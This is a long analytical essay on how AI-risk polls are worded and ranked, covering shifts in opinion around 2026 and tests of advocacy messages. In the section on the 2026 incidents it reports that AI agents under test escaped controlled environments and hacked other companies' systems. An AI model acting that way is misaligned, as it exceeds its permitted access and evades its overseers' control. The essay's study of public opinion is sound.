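The AI Policy Institute stated its aims openly in *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI as New Institute Launches*. It observed that much of the public discussion had been about jobs, promised to focus on preventing catastrophe and extinction, and said it wanted to "both gauge and shape public opinion". Those aims are a reason to read its questions closely, but a pollster with a cause doesn't always get the ranking it might prefer. In its first poll, for which YouGov surveyed 1,001 voters in July 2023, the leading risk of seven was an everyday kind of misuse, AI being used to hack personal data, at 81%.

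Some of the AI Policy Institute's later questions limited the answers people could give. Its *AIPI Survey* asked whether regulation should focus on "weaker but known threats" or "more dangerous but unknown threats". Of those asked, 53% chose the unknown threats, 19% chose the known ones and 28% didn't know. The introduction gave misinformation and bias as examples of the weaker threats, so anyone who considered misinformation the gravest danger had to choose an option labelled "weaker". The result shows that people would rather prevent greater dangers than lesser ones, but it doesn't show which dangers they consider greater.

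In the same survey, 66% said it was more important to keep dangerous models away from bad actors, while 19% said it was more important to provide AI's benefits to everyone. The AI Policy Institute's *Vast Majority of US voters of All Political Affiliations* reports a similar split, with 71% preferring to restrict dangerous capabilities and 15% preferring wider access and lower prices. Both results suggest that voters put safety ahead of access. Neither shows how voters rank misuse against job loss or rogue AI, because each question compared a danger with a benefit rather than with another danger.

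Leaving out a middle option can have a large effect. When the institute asked whether AI progress should be going faster or slower, with no third answer, 83% chose slower. In Public First's American survey of March 2023, 33% wanted to slow AI development, 11% wanted to accelerate it and 39% wanted it to continue at around the same pace, according to AI Impacts' *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022), a regularly updated list of polls. Of the 44% who wanted a change of pace, three quarters chose slower. The missing middle option could therefore explain most of the 50-point difference between the surveys, although they also differed in date and sample.

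The Center for Growth and Opportunity, a research organisation, had YouGov ask 1,000 voters to rank their concerns about AI. It concluded that national security and job loss worried the public more than machines gaining control. Its account of the leading concerns also names transparency and bias, but not fraud. If fraud wasn't on the list, voters afraid of scams would have had to choose a substitute such as national security, which isn't a close match.

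Climate Power (2026), an environmental advocacy group, used much more vivid wording in its question about data centers. Sixty percent of respondents ranked among their top concerns that tech companies would "pressure local governments to give up public lands or farmlands", and 64% chose an option about utility costs, which specified that families living nearby would pay them. Either option might have scored lower if it had been worded as "land use" or "energy prices", but measuring the difference would require testing both wordings.

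### Different lists, different winners

Four American surveys conducted between March and August 2023 had four different winners, according to AI Impacts.

| Survey | Leading harm |
|---|---|
| Public First, March | Rising unemployment, of seven risks |
| Harvard CAPS/Harris, July | Misinformation, of five risks (79%) |
| AI Policy Institute/YouGov, July | AI hacking personal data, of seven risks (81%) |
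| YouGov, August | Misleading video and audio deepfakes (85%) |

The last three top-ranked fears are forms of misuse or often involve it. Harvard CAPS/Harris asked how real each risk was, while YouGov and the AI Policy Institute asked how concerned people were. The three percentages therefore don't show that people worried most about deepfakes.

Counting which harm ranks first also favours the kind of harm with the most options. Suppose a survey asks people to rate their worry about five forms of misuse and about job loss, and the public is equally worried about all six. Random variation in the sample will put a form of misuse first about five times in six. Comparing job loss with the highest-rated form of misuse, as the earlier comparison of rating surveys did, therefore gives misuse a small advantage. This matters less when the gap is large, because sampling error can't account for much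 of it.

### Splitting a fear into several options

When people can pick only one fear, splitting a fear into several options can lower its rank. Suppose that, of 100 people, 40 fear misuse most, 35 fear job loss most and 25 fear loss of control most. If the poll has one option for each, misuse comes first. But if the pollster splits misuse into fraud, surveillance, propaganda and weapons, and the 40 people divide equally among them, each form of misuse gets 10 picks. Job loss then comes first and loss of control second, although nobody has changed their mind.

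If everyone must make three picks, the ranking depends on how they use the second and third. Suppose everyone picks their greatest fear first, and the other picks are spread evenly across the four forms of misuse. Of the 300 picks, job loss still gets 35 and loss of control 25. The remaining 240 give each form of misuse 60, so misuse takes the first four places.

| Question put to the same 100 people | Each misuse option | Job loss | Loss of control |
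|---|---|---|---|
| One pick, misuse as a single option | 40 | 35 | 25 |
| One pick, misuse split into four | 10 | 35 | 25 |
| Three picks, all spare picks on misuse | 60 | 35 | 25 |
| Three picks, spare picks spread over all other options | 46 | 61 | 55 |

The assumption about spare picks is strong. If people instead spread their spare picks evenly over every option they haven't already chosen, job loss leads with 61 and loss of control ranks above each form of misuse, as the bottom row shows.

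A small departure from the assumption can change which fear ranks first. If *x* people move one spare pick from misuse to job loss, and the remaining picks are still evenly spread, job loss gets 35 + *x* and each form of misuse gets (240 − *x*)/4. The two are equal when *x* is 20, so job loss leads if more than 20 of the 65 people who didn't put it first give it a spare pick. That could easily happen, since many people worry about both misuse and their jobs.

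When each person picks only one option, a reader can partly undo the splitting by adding the shares of related options. In the example, this restores the 40 for misuse. It doesn't work when people pick three, because the sum counts some people more than once.

### Experiments on the form of a question

In the example, people's greatest fears stay the same whatever the list. Experiments on other subjects suggest that lists also change what people have in mind. In *Questions and Answers in Attitude Surveys* (1981), Schuman and Presser gave randomly chosen groups the same questions with or without a list of answers. One question asked what was the most important thing for children to learn to prepare them for life. About 62% chose "to think for themselves" when it was on the list, but only about 5% volunteered a similar answer when there was no list.

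Some people given no list probably valued independent thinking but thought of something else first, or described it in words that the researchers put in another category. The experiment suggests that leaving a harm from AI off a poll's list can greatly reduce the number of people who name it.

The order of the list also affects what people choose. In *An Evaluation of a Cognitive Theory of Response-Order Effects in Survey Measurement* (1987), Krosnick and Alwin analysed an experiment in the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey. Respondents chose the three most desirable qualities in a child from a card listing 13, and a randomly selected group saw the list in reverse. People tended to choose a quality more often when it was near the top of the card, and the effect was stronger among those with less education and smaller vocabularies. Krosnick and Alwin proposed that some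 people settle for the first acceptable answers they come to, without weighing the whole list.

Pollsters can reduce this problem by varying the order. AP-NORC (2023), a survey partnership between the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, reversed the answer options for half its sample in a poll about AI and the 2024 election. Those options were a scale from "increase a lot" to "decrease a lot", not a list of harms. Reversing a list puts the first and last options at the top equally often, but leaves middle options near the middle. Clearer Thinking avoided this by showing its 16 concerns in random order.

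Changing the format does not always change the ranking. In *The Measurement of Values in Surveys* (1985), Alwin and Krosnick compared people who ranked desirable qualities in a child with people who rated each one. The overall order was much the same in both groups, although the relationships between the items differed. The earlier example, in which misinformation went from last to first, therefore shows that a large change is possible but not that it is usual.

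In *Support Theory* (1994), Tversky and Koehler tested unpacking directly, using judgements of probability. One group of Stanford students estimated the chance that a randomly chosen death would be due to natural causes, and their average answer was 58%. Another group estimated the chances of heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, and their average answers added up to 73%, about a quarter higher, even though the three categories cover the same deaths.

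Splitting "misuse" into four options might likewise remind people of dangers they hadn't considered, such as a cloned voice on the telephone. If it raised the number who feared misuse most by the same proportion, the 40 in the worked example would become about 50, and each of the four options would get 12 or 13 picks. Job loss would fall to about 29 if the other two fears shrank in proportion, but it would still lead. When people can pick only one option, misuse would lose much more from the divided vote than it would gain from the reminder. This is only a rough estimate, because it applies a result about probability to a question about fear.

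A split-ballot experiment on AI harms could measure both effects. A random half of the sample would see one option for misuse and the other half would see four, with everything else identical. The pollster could then compare the share who chose misuse in the first half with the share who chose any of its four forms in the second. Clearer Thinking's randomised test of longer descriptions showed everyone the same 16 concerns, so it didn't measure the effect of splitting an option.

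### Different wordings of losing control

Fear of losing control of AI can look almost universal or fairly uncommon, depending on the poll.

| What respondents considered | Poll | Answers counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government ensuring that AI stays under human control | AP-NORC, October 2026 | Extremely or very important | About 80% |
| Future AI systems threatening human survival | Quinnipiac, September 2026 | Very or somewhat concerned | 73% |
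| AI having unpredictable consequences that people can't ultimately control | Reuters/Ipsos, May 2023 | Believe it | 67% |
| Uncontrollable effects so harmful that they risk humankind's future | Reuters/Ipsos, May 2023 | Believe it | 61% |
| Human extinction | ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos, October 2026 | High risk | 33% |

The 40-point gap between the Quinnipiac and ABC News results may come largely from the answer scales. Counting only the "very concerned" gives 38% in the Quinnipiac poll, close to the 33% in the ABC News poll who saw a high risk of extinction, though the two groups need not be the same people.

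AP-NORC's figure is probably higher because the question asked about a goal for government, and people can support a goal without expecting the danger, just as they can support fire regulations without expecting a fire. A more lenient cut-off can't be the reason, because the figure excludes everyone who considered human control only somewhat important. Human control was about level with protecting workers in this poll, according to the Associated Press' *64% of Americans say AI is developing too fast, AP-NORC poll finds* (2026), whereas rogue AI was 37 points behind job loss in Anthropic's survey.

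Respondents rated some goals higher than others. The Los Angeles Times reports that only about half gave high importance to promoting technological innovation, and slightly fewer to competing with China. But the reported goals didn't include preventing fraud or terrorism, so the poll can't show whether people consider human control more important than preventing misuse.

The two Reuters/Ipsos results are better for judging the effect of severity because they come from the same poll of 4,415 Americans. Agreement was 6 points lower when the consequences were bad enough to endanger humankind, a modest drop given how much worse that outcome is. The words "could" and "would risk" may have kept the drop small, since people can agree that something might endanger humanity without thinking that it probably will.

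In another survey on AI Impacts' list, 67% were concerned about AI becoming uncontrollable, while 51% thought humans would not be able to control it. At least 16% were therefore concerned without holding that belief. This is not necessarily inconsistent, because people can worry about an outcome they think will probably be avoided.

Asking for a number can be just as unreliable. In 2023, Public First found a median estimate of 1% for the chance that advanced AI would cause human extinction within a hundred years, but respondents chose from six answers, of which 1% was the third lowest. Rethink Priorities found a median of 15% for extinction by 2100. AI Impacts' *US public opinion on AI, September 2023* (2023) argues that people's true estimate must be much lower than 15%, because they consider several other risks greater. If nuclear war, climate change and a pandemic were each more likely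 than AI to cause extinction, the four together would exceed 60%, and few people plan their lives as though they believe that. The argument is persuasive against the 15%, but it does not show that 1% is right. Some respondents may have picked a low answer simply because the list offered several.

Poll results also differed when the wording was the same. In June and July 2023, three pollsters asked whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. YouGov found that 55% agreed, Rethink Priorities 59% and the AI Policy Institute 70%. The institute surveyed voters, not all adults, and earlier questions or the available answers may also have affected the results. A gap of this size between two polls therefore isn't enough to show that the wording mattered.

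Another difficulty is that pollsters often change several words at once, as POLITICO's poll did. In that poll, 49% of people who had voted for Kamala Harris favoured a plan to build more data centers. Support among these voters fell to 28% when the question described a push by Donald Trump to develop AI models by building data centers. The second wording introduced both Trump and AI. Barry Rabe, a public policy scholar quoted by Plautz and Marshall, thought both labels were politically damaging, Trump's name particularly so among Democrats and undecided voters. A question that mentioned AI without Trump would help to separate their effects.

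The same approach would work for loss of control. A pollster could randomly split a sample into four groups and ask two of them about extinction and two about AI escaping human control. For each subject, one group would say how worried they were and the other how high they thought the risk was. Comparing the groups would show how much of the difference came from the wording and how much from the scale.

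### A checklist for reading a ranking

- Find the exact question. A list of objections to data centers is not a list of fears about AI.
- Find out who wrote the list and what they campaign for or sell, then look for harms they left out.
- Count the options for each kind of harm. Several forms of misuse can divide the vote in a pick-list, but they give misuse more chances to come first in a rating battery.
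- Add up the percentages. A total well above 100% means that people could choose more than one answer.
- Check whether one option describes a catastrophe while another describes a harm of any size.
- See which answers the headline figure includes, especially whether "somewhat concerned" counts.
- Check whether the pollster varied the order of the options.

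## Repeated polls before and after the AI agent incidents of 2026

In the second half of July 2026, AI companies began to disclose that agents they were testing had got into other organisations' computer systems. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI's agents escaped a controlled test and hacked another company, and that neither company knew at first. Anthropic disclosed break-ins by its models at the end of the month. In September, an Anthropic researcher resigned publicly over fears that AI could wipe out humanity. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then called for slower development, and The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman and SpaceXAI's Elon Musk agreed with him.

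There were now real cases of loss of control, which most people had known only from films. Before the incidents, The Argument had suggested that public opinion can move quickly once a theoretical danger becomes real. Testing this requires a question that a pollster asked in the same words before and after the incidents. The date of the later poll also matters, because an August poll could pick up reactions to the break-ins but not to the September warnings, while a late September poll would mix the two.

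### Overall attitudes to AI

The clearest before-and-after measure comes from the Quinnipiac University Poll, which has asked three times whether AI will do more harm or more good in people's day-to-day lives. The share expecting more harm rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026, before the incidents, and was 53% in the poll released on September 30.

The March poll had a margin of error of 3.3 points. If September's was similar, the margin on the change between them is about 4.7 points. The true change could then be between a fall of almost 7 points and a rise of almost 3, so a large rise is unlikely. But fear of losing control could still have grown, because the question is about people's own daily lives. Someone alarmed that AI agents had hacked a company might not expect AI to cause any harm at home or at work.

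In Reuters/Ipsos polls, the share of respondents who thought AI was having a negative impact on society rose from 36% in August to 39% in the poll that ended on September 20, according to The Straits Times. September's margin of error was 3 points and August's was presumably similar, so the rise could be chance. If it was real, the September warnings are a more likely cause than the break-ins, because the first disclosures of the break-ins came before the August poll. The 39% was the highest figure in the series, but Reuters/Ipsos only began asking the question in March.

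YouGov reported a stronger trend in *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), which draws on a poll for The Economist from September 18–21. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* describes a similar change in the United Kingdom after a week of warnings about the technology. These findings are compatible with Quinnipiac's, because people can come to see AI's risks as more serious without changing what they expect in their own lives.

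Surveys can detect changes in opinion about AI within a few months. The Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed about 1,300 people in February and March 2026 and again in June and July, finishing on July 19, before OpenAI and Anthropic made their disclosures. Opposition to new data centers in people's own areas rose from 49% to 61%. The share expecting AI to have a negative impact on the country went from 42% to 39%, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

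The center interviewed 1,241 of these people both times, which makes its estimates of change more precise. The 95% interval for the rise in opposition to data centers ran from 9 to 16 points when the center compared each person's two answers, and from 7 to 17 when it compared the two full samples. Interviewing the same people again after the incidents would be a good way to measure any effect on general attitudes. It would be less useful for measuring changes in how people rank their fears, because the center asked about AI's impact on seven areas in the spring and six different ones in the summer, so it asked about no area twice.

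### Expectations of job losses

Polls by Quinnipiac, Pew Research Center and Gallup have all found a growing share of Americans expecting AI to reduce the number of jobs. Pew's findings are in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), and Gallup's, from research with Bentley University, are in *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026).

| Pollster | What respondents expected | Earlier reading | 2026 reading |
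|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac | Fewer job opportunities | 56% (April 2025) | 70% (March) |
| Pew | Fewer jobs over the next 20 years | 64% (2024) | 71% (June) |
| Gallup | Fewer jobs over the next 10 years | 73% (2025) | 79% |

Quinnipiac finished its interviews on March 23 and Pew on June 28, so neither increase can be a reaction to the incidents. Gallup's article doesn't give its 2026 interview dates. Gallup's rise looks smaller over a longer period, because the figure was 75% before it fell to 73%.

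Sampling error is unlikely to explain the seven-point rise Pew found. Pew Research Center (2026) reports a margin of error of 1.8 points for its 3,488 respondents. If the 2024 survey had a similar margin, the margin of error on the rise would be about 2.5 points.

Pew and Gallup both found a particularly large rise among adults under 30, from 61% to 73% in Pew's polls and from 62% to 75% in Gallup's. Their results differed more for older workers, with Gallup finding a nine-point rise among people aged 45 to 59 and Pew a three-point rise among those aged 50 to 64.

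Growing worry about AI in general doesn't fully explain the job results. Pew Research Center also asks whether people are more concerned or more excited about the increased use of AI in daily life. The share who were more concerned rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, and was also 52% in June 2026. Among people aged 50 to 64, that share fell from 56% in 2024 to 47% in 2026, even though slightly more of them expected job losses. Young adults became more pessimistic on both questions.

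In Quinnipiac University polls, the share of employed people who were at least somewhat concerned that AI might make their own job obsolete also rose, from 21% in April 2025 to 30% in March 2026. This question measures fear better than the job forecasts do, since people can expect AI to destroy jobs without being troubled by it, but these polls, too, were taken before the incidents. In September, CBS News described concern about AI taking jobs as wide and long-standing but gave no figures that would show whether it had grown.

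### Fear of losing control

In October 2026, 62% of voters in a Reuters/Ipsos poll said that AI could get out of control and put humankind's future at risk, roughly the same share as in August 2025. This suggests that real break-ins by AI agents did little to spread the belief, but the two samples may not match. Ipsos interviewed 4,446 adults in August 2025, not only voters, and its release on that poll doesn't include this question. If the earlier figure covers all adults, and voters tend to worry less than non-voters, the belief could have become more common among voters even though the percentage barely changed.

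The belief was already common in 2023. The Star's *AI threatens humanity's future, 61% of Americans say* (2023) reports a Reuters/Ipsos poll from that May with a similar question. The word "could" may help explain why the figures are so stable. Someone who once thought a catastrophe barely possible and now thinks it probable would agree both times.

In April 2023, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 adults how concerned they were about AI causing the end of the human race, and 46% were very or somewhat concerned. The figure was 43% when YouGov repeated the question that November, and 36% by the end of 2024, in a survey of 1,110 adults reported in MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?*. The 2024 survey also covered jobs and the economy, which may have affected the answers, but there is no sign that this fear was growing steadily before the incidents.

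According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals concerned about this rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in September 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. If a quarter of adults are liberals, their 19-point rise alone would add nearly 5 points to the national figure.

These two readings are more than three years apart, so they can't show whether liberals reacted to the incidents. Liberals and conservatives may also have followed politicians they trust. The Blaze reports that in September Bernie Sanders, a left-wing senator, proposed banning the development of superintelligence, and that Donald Trump rejected the idea because he wanted America to lead in AI.

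In Rethink Priorities' 2023 poll, a slightly larger share of Republicans than Democrats named AI as the most likely cause of extinction, but the parties have since reversed. The difference in format probably isn't the only reason for the reversal, because liberals and conservatives changed places in a similar way on YouGov's repeated question.

### Headlines without an earlier reading

Many reports of rising fear rely on a poll question with no earlier results for comparison. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026), for example, described a POLITICO poll for which Public First interviewed 2,064 adults on September 13–15, just after Amodei's call for a slowdown. In that poll, 17% said AI was almost certain to destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk that it would and 26% saw a moderate risk.

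These answers add up to a majority of 63%, but "terrified" is Landymore's word, and the poll asked about the size of the risk, not about fear. Without the "moderate" answers, the total is 37%. The "now" in the title suggests a change, but the article gives no earlier figure. The similar 61% from May 2023 is a reason to doubt that majority concern about humanity's future is new.

The size of the party gap also depends on the question. In the poll, 17% of both Trump and Harris voters thought AI was almost certain to destroy humanity. Landymore reports that 60% of Trump voters and 70% of Harris voters saw at least a moderate risk. Days later, the poll for The Economist found that 29% of Republicans and 53% of Democrats considered AI's risks very serious, a gap of 24 points.

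Chapman University's annual survey of Americans' fears included questions specifically about AI for the first time in 2026, so the two AI fears in that year's top ten could not have appeared there before. Gazzetta's *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη μπήκε για πρώτη φορά στους 10 μεγαλύτερους φόβους*, a Greek news story published that November, reports that AI had entered the top ten for the first time. AI harming the political process came third, with 52% afraid or very afraid, and AI harming the economy came seventh, with 50%. The interviews took place in April, three months before the disclosures.

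Comparing answers to different questions can create an apparent trend in either direction. In March 2026, 51% of Americans told Quinnipiac that AI was developing faster than they had expected. In October, 64% said in an AP-NORC poll that it was developing too fast, according to Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026). The 13-point difference doesn't show that disapproval rose, because the March question measured surprise at the pace. Quinnipiac's own polls could suggest a fall in concern, since 80% were concerned about AI in March and 73% were concerned in September that it could threaten human survival. However, the September question was about a much narrower danger.

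### Has the order of fears changed?

Pollsters do not seem to have asked the public about misuse in the same words both before and after the incidents. In August 2025, 77% were concerned about political chaos, but no follow-up has been published. It is therefore impossible to tell whether concern about loss of control has grown relative to concern about misuse.

The September polls show that fear of autonomous agents hadn't overtaken fear of misuse. Quinnipiac has asked people to choose between the two only once, after the break-ins and the warnings, and misuse led by 52% to 33%. About one American in ten would have to switch from misuse to agents to close that gap, since each switch narrows it by two people. If the incidents had already made more people choose agents, the lead must have been larger before.

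The incidents could also have increased fear of misuse. If agents can break into a company when nobody has told them to, people may conclude that criminals could use the same agents to attack a bank or a hospital. Fear of misuse and fear of losing control could then both grow while their ranking stayed the same.

There is no sign that loss of control has caught up with job loss either. Expectations of job losses rose by 6 to 14 points in the three series, while the share who thought AI could endanger humankind stayed about the same. The job series measure expectations, so they can't show the gap between the two fears. But an October poll by ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos found that nearly twice as many people saw a high risk of job losses as saw a high risk of extinction. It is unknown whether misuse has gained on job loss, and polls disagreed about which ranked higher even before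 the incidents.

If Reuters and Ipsos repeated their August 2025 list of AI fears, which included political chaos, job loss and uncontrollable consequences, the results would largely show whether the public's fears have changed. With another sample of about 4,400 adults, the margin of error on each change would be about 2 percentage points.

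## What advocates conclude from the ranking, and experiments on their messages

People who campaign for AI safety, meaning precautions against severe harm from AI, use these polls to decide which harms to talk about. Many are most afraid of extinction or loss of control, which the public tends to rank lower. Some conclude they should campaign on more common fears. Others want to change the public's mind, and a third group hopes to unite people with different fears behind one policy.

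### Campaigning on jobs and children

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in detail for the first approach in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. They accept that AI could cause human extinction. But they argue that lobbyists and officials mostly decide issues that voters care little about, so governments won't regulate AI against the industry's wishes until the public cares about it.

Trippenbach and colleagues give three psychological reasons why extinction is a poor subject for a campaign. People avoid reminders of death. They also underestimate exponential growth, which makes forecasts of very rapid AI progress sound unrealistic, and they engage less with dangers unlike anything they have experienced. The researchers acknowledge that they inferred these effects from research on other subjects and have no direct experimental evidence that the effects apply to AI.

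In June 2025, the Seismic Foundation, where Trippenbach and Scala work, surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Poland. Sixty percent were concerned about AI's effect on relationships and 57% about its effect on jobs. AI itself ranked below problems such as war, climate change and unemployment. The proposed strategy is therefore to start with problems people already care about and then ask for rules that would also guard against catastrophe. For example, anger over a teenager's suicide after conversations with a chatbot could lead to mandatory safety testing, independent audits and legal liability for AI companies.

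To find out which messages would make people most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition, Trippenbach and colleagues surveyed 1,063 Americans online on October 20–21, 2025. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival. In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four messages chosen at random and picked the most and the least compelling. This method is called maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff. Each respondent saw each message just over three times on average.

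Jobs scored highest of the six themes, and children also scored well. Weapons drew modest interest. Existential risk scored lowest overall and was worst or second-worst in most demographic groups, though it placed fourth among people aged 18 to 24. Weapons are the closest of these themes to misuse, so the order resembles Anthropic's ranking, with job loss above misuse and misuse above rogue AI. But the test had no theme for fraud, surveillance or deepfakes, the forms of misuse people often rank highest.

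MaxDiff scores are relative, so one theme has to come last even if all 18 messages, or none of them, would persuade someone to sign a petition. The test therefore supports the claim that jobs are a better subject than extinction, but not the conclusion that extinction is "not an effective theme". Three messages per theme is also a small sample, so one message can change a theme's result. A message about an AI therapist that made its user doubt reality lowered the mental health theme's average. Without it, the average rose to zero, the point at which people pick messages as best and worst about equally often.

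*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a forum post by a technology founder, reaches the same conclusion. It argues that safety advocates open with the subject least likely to mobilise people, and that regulation needs an organised public behind it to survive the industry's lobbying.

### Campaigning on extinction

The best-known appeal of the second kind is a one-sentence statement that the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published in May 2023. It called for the world to treat extinction from AI as a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and leading AI scientists and company heads signed it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute gave a blunter warning in the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

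The main argument for starting with extinction is that a campaign on lesser harms could win and still leave the greater danger in place. Retraining helps a worker who has lost a job to AI, but it doesn't make AI systems easier to control. Trippenbach and colleagues concede that their own strategy could stop at parental controls for chatbots or content warnings. People who start with extinction can also see its low rank as a reason to discuss it more, since voters are unlikely to demand protection from a danger nobody has asked them to take seriously.

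*Voters are surprisingly open to talking about AI risk*, a post by an experienced political canvasser, reports that voters have become willing to discuss existential risk, apparently within about six months. It recommends that people campaigning for sympathetic politicians raise the subject more often. But canvassers hear only from people who open the door and keep talking, and a voter who agrees that AI is dangerous may be thinking of scammers.

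There is also some evidence that short explanations can persuade people. In a pilot described in *Effective AI Outreach*, people spent an average of three minutes on material about catastrophic risks. Afterwards, 79% said they were more concerned about those risks and 80% said they were more supportive of federal regulation. These figures probably overstate the effect, because people who have just read a warning can guess which answer its author wants.

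Getting people who believe in the risk to treat it as a political priority is harder. In The Argument's poll, voters who expected AI to cause extinction were hardly more likely than others to put AI among their top issues. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* looked at the 26% of Americans who rejected the Center for AI Safety's statement. Their most common reason, given by 36%, was that other priorities, particularly climate change, mattered more. Better arguments that AI could cause extinction might not change these people's minds, since many of them objected to making it a priority.

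### Campaigning for one policy

*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* states the idea behind the third approach in its title. If becoming more worried about one harm also makes people more worried about others, advocates don't have to choose among them. Clearer Thinking's survey found positive correlations between worries, which is consistent with this idea. But the survey compared different people at one time, so it doesn't show that raising one worry raises another.

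*The 2028 presidential primaries could be crucial for AI outcomes* suggests replying to voters who are already concerned about AI by agreeing that job loss could be severe and adding that, in the average expert's opinion, AI "might well kill us all". The second claim overstates the expert view. In a survey of machine learning researchers, the median respondent gave a 5% probability to outcomes such as human extinction.

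A joint campaign also needs a policy that people with different fears would support. Legal liability is one candidate. Toscano and Stone (2026), in *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed almost 6,200 Americans for the Institute for Family Studies, which has campaigned against federal attempts to stop states regulating AI. They asked whether AI companies should face major fines or penalties in five situations:

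- AI convinces a depressed teenager to commit suicide, 70%
- AI gives instructions to a terrorist, 70%
- an AI system goes rogue and shuts down a power plant, 69%
- AI causes a major error in a legal case, 58%
- AI gives a student incorrect study help, 43%

Support for penalties was almost identical for the second item, misuse, and the third, loss of control. In Quinnipiac's two-way comparison, by contrast, misuse led by 19 points. People can support a safeguard without expecting the danger, so even a harm that few put first can attract wide support for a penalty. Support for penalizing loss of control was probably also higher because the rogue AI in this question shut down a power plant rather than destroying civilization.

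Liability suits smaller harms better than catastrophic ones. The prospect of paying damages may make a company more careful, and the money can compensate the victims of a power cut. But a company could go bankrupt long before it had compensated the victims of an engineered pandemic, and nobody could sue after human extinction. For the worst harms, advocates would want a policy that takes effect before the harm occurs, such as independent testing.

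### Support for oversight in eight versions

The AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, polled 1,007 likely voters on several policies of this kind on June 10–11, 2026, with a margin of error of 4.2 points. Support for federal oversight ranged from 59% to 78% across eight questions (*The AI Safety Majority*, 2026). The last column of the table comes from the exact wording in the institute's *AI Toplines* (2026).

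| Oversight option and any alternative | For | Against | Specific dangers in the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory standards, or no regulation | 78% | 8% | Bioweapons; AI evading human control |
| Mandatory testing before release | 71% | 13% | Bad actors turning AI into a weapon |
| Focus on safety review, or on AI opportunity | 69% | 19% | Cyberattacks, bioweapons, nuclear attacks, threats to infrastructure |
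| Formal review like that for new drugs, or light-touch oversight | 68% | 20% | None |
| Required review, or voluntary review | 65% | 22% | None |
| Formal review before release | 65% | 19% | None |
| Government-led standards, or company-led | 62% | 24% | None |
| Government testing for national security risks | 59% | 23% | Cyberattacks, bioweapons, nuclear attacks |

Majorities supported oversight however the institute asked, even though most of the questions included an argument against it. But the eight versions differ mainly in the policy and the alternative to it, and the dangers they mention vary only incidentally. None mentions job loss. Loss of control appears once, together with bioweapons, so it's unclear which of the two persuaded the 78% who favored oversight in that version. Support averages 66% across the three questions that mention only deliberate attacks and 65% across the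 four that mention no specific danger. The small difference weakly suggests that people don't need to hear about misuse to want oversight, though the policies varied too much for a fair comparison.

Three statements about controlling AI drew even more support. Among respondents, 86% agreed that the most powerful systems should have a guaranteed off switch, and 82% agreed that companies shouldn't build AI smarter than humans until they can show that they can control it. But these questions mentioned no opposing arguments or drawbacks, and people tend to agree with statements presented that way. The third statement, with 84% agreement, combined the claim that there is a serious risk of losing control of AI with a call for Congress to address it. Someone who considered the risk small but wanted Congress to look into it would have had trouble answering.

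The AI Policy Institute also asked voters about a temporary ban on AI systems more powerful than today's, a policy that some people who fear extinction want. Voters preferred mandatory standards to the ban by 66% to 21%, but they preferred the ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%. Both supporters and opponents of a ban could therefore cite the poll. It gives more support to an alliance around standards, which voters preferred to both a ban and no regulation.

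Support for rules also seems to persist despite the common objection that they would help China. In a February 2026 survey of 1,741 registered voters, Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026) found that voters still chose regulation when told that America might lose its lead as a result.

To find out whether combining fears wins more support than naming one, a pollster would have to keep the policy the same and randomly vary the reason given for it. One group would read that testing protects jobs, another that it stops terrorists, another that it keeps AI under control, and a fourth would read all three reasons. The institute didn't vary the reasons this way, so its results can't answer the question.

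### Do warnings of extinction distract from other harms?

Some researchers object to extinction campaigns because they think speculative dangers draw attention away from harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions and deepfake pornography. If they are right, combining the two kinds of fear could backfire. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested for this distraction in three online experiments with 10,800 participants between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

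In each experiment, one group read five headlines and opening passages about existential risks from AI. A second group read about immediate harms and a third about benefits, while a control group read nothing. To keep the style constant, Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the manner of *The New York Times*. Participants then rated how capable AI is of causing various harms, how likely those harms are within ten years, and how great their impact would be. The table shows how the existential-risk headlines changed the average ratings.

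| Rating | Earlier experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28 (first) | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18 (first) | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | +0.36 (second) | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | −0.42 (second) | +0.11 |

Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With that many tests, three or four would look significant by chance at the usual 5% threshold, even if the headlines had no effect. After they corrected for this, both increases in the top row of the table and the +0.18 remained significant. The headlines made people more likely to think AI capable of existential harm, and there was no consistent sign that they made immediate harms seem less serious.

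The only sign that extinction headlines distract from immediate harms is the −0.42 estimate, which narrowly missed significance after the correction. The larger third experiment didn't reproduce it. Its estimate was +0.11 (*p* = 0.45), which implies a standard error of about 0.15 and a 95% interval from roughly −0.2 to +0.4. So if extinction headlines do reduce the perceived impact of immediate harms, the reduction is probably no more than about 0.2 points on a ten-point scale.

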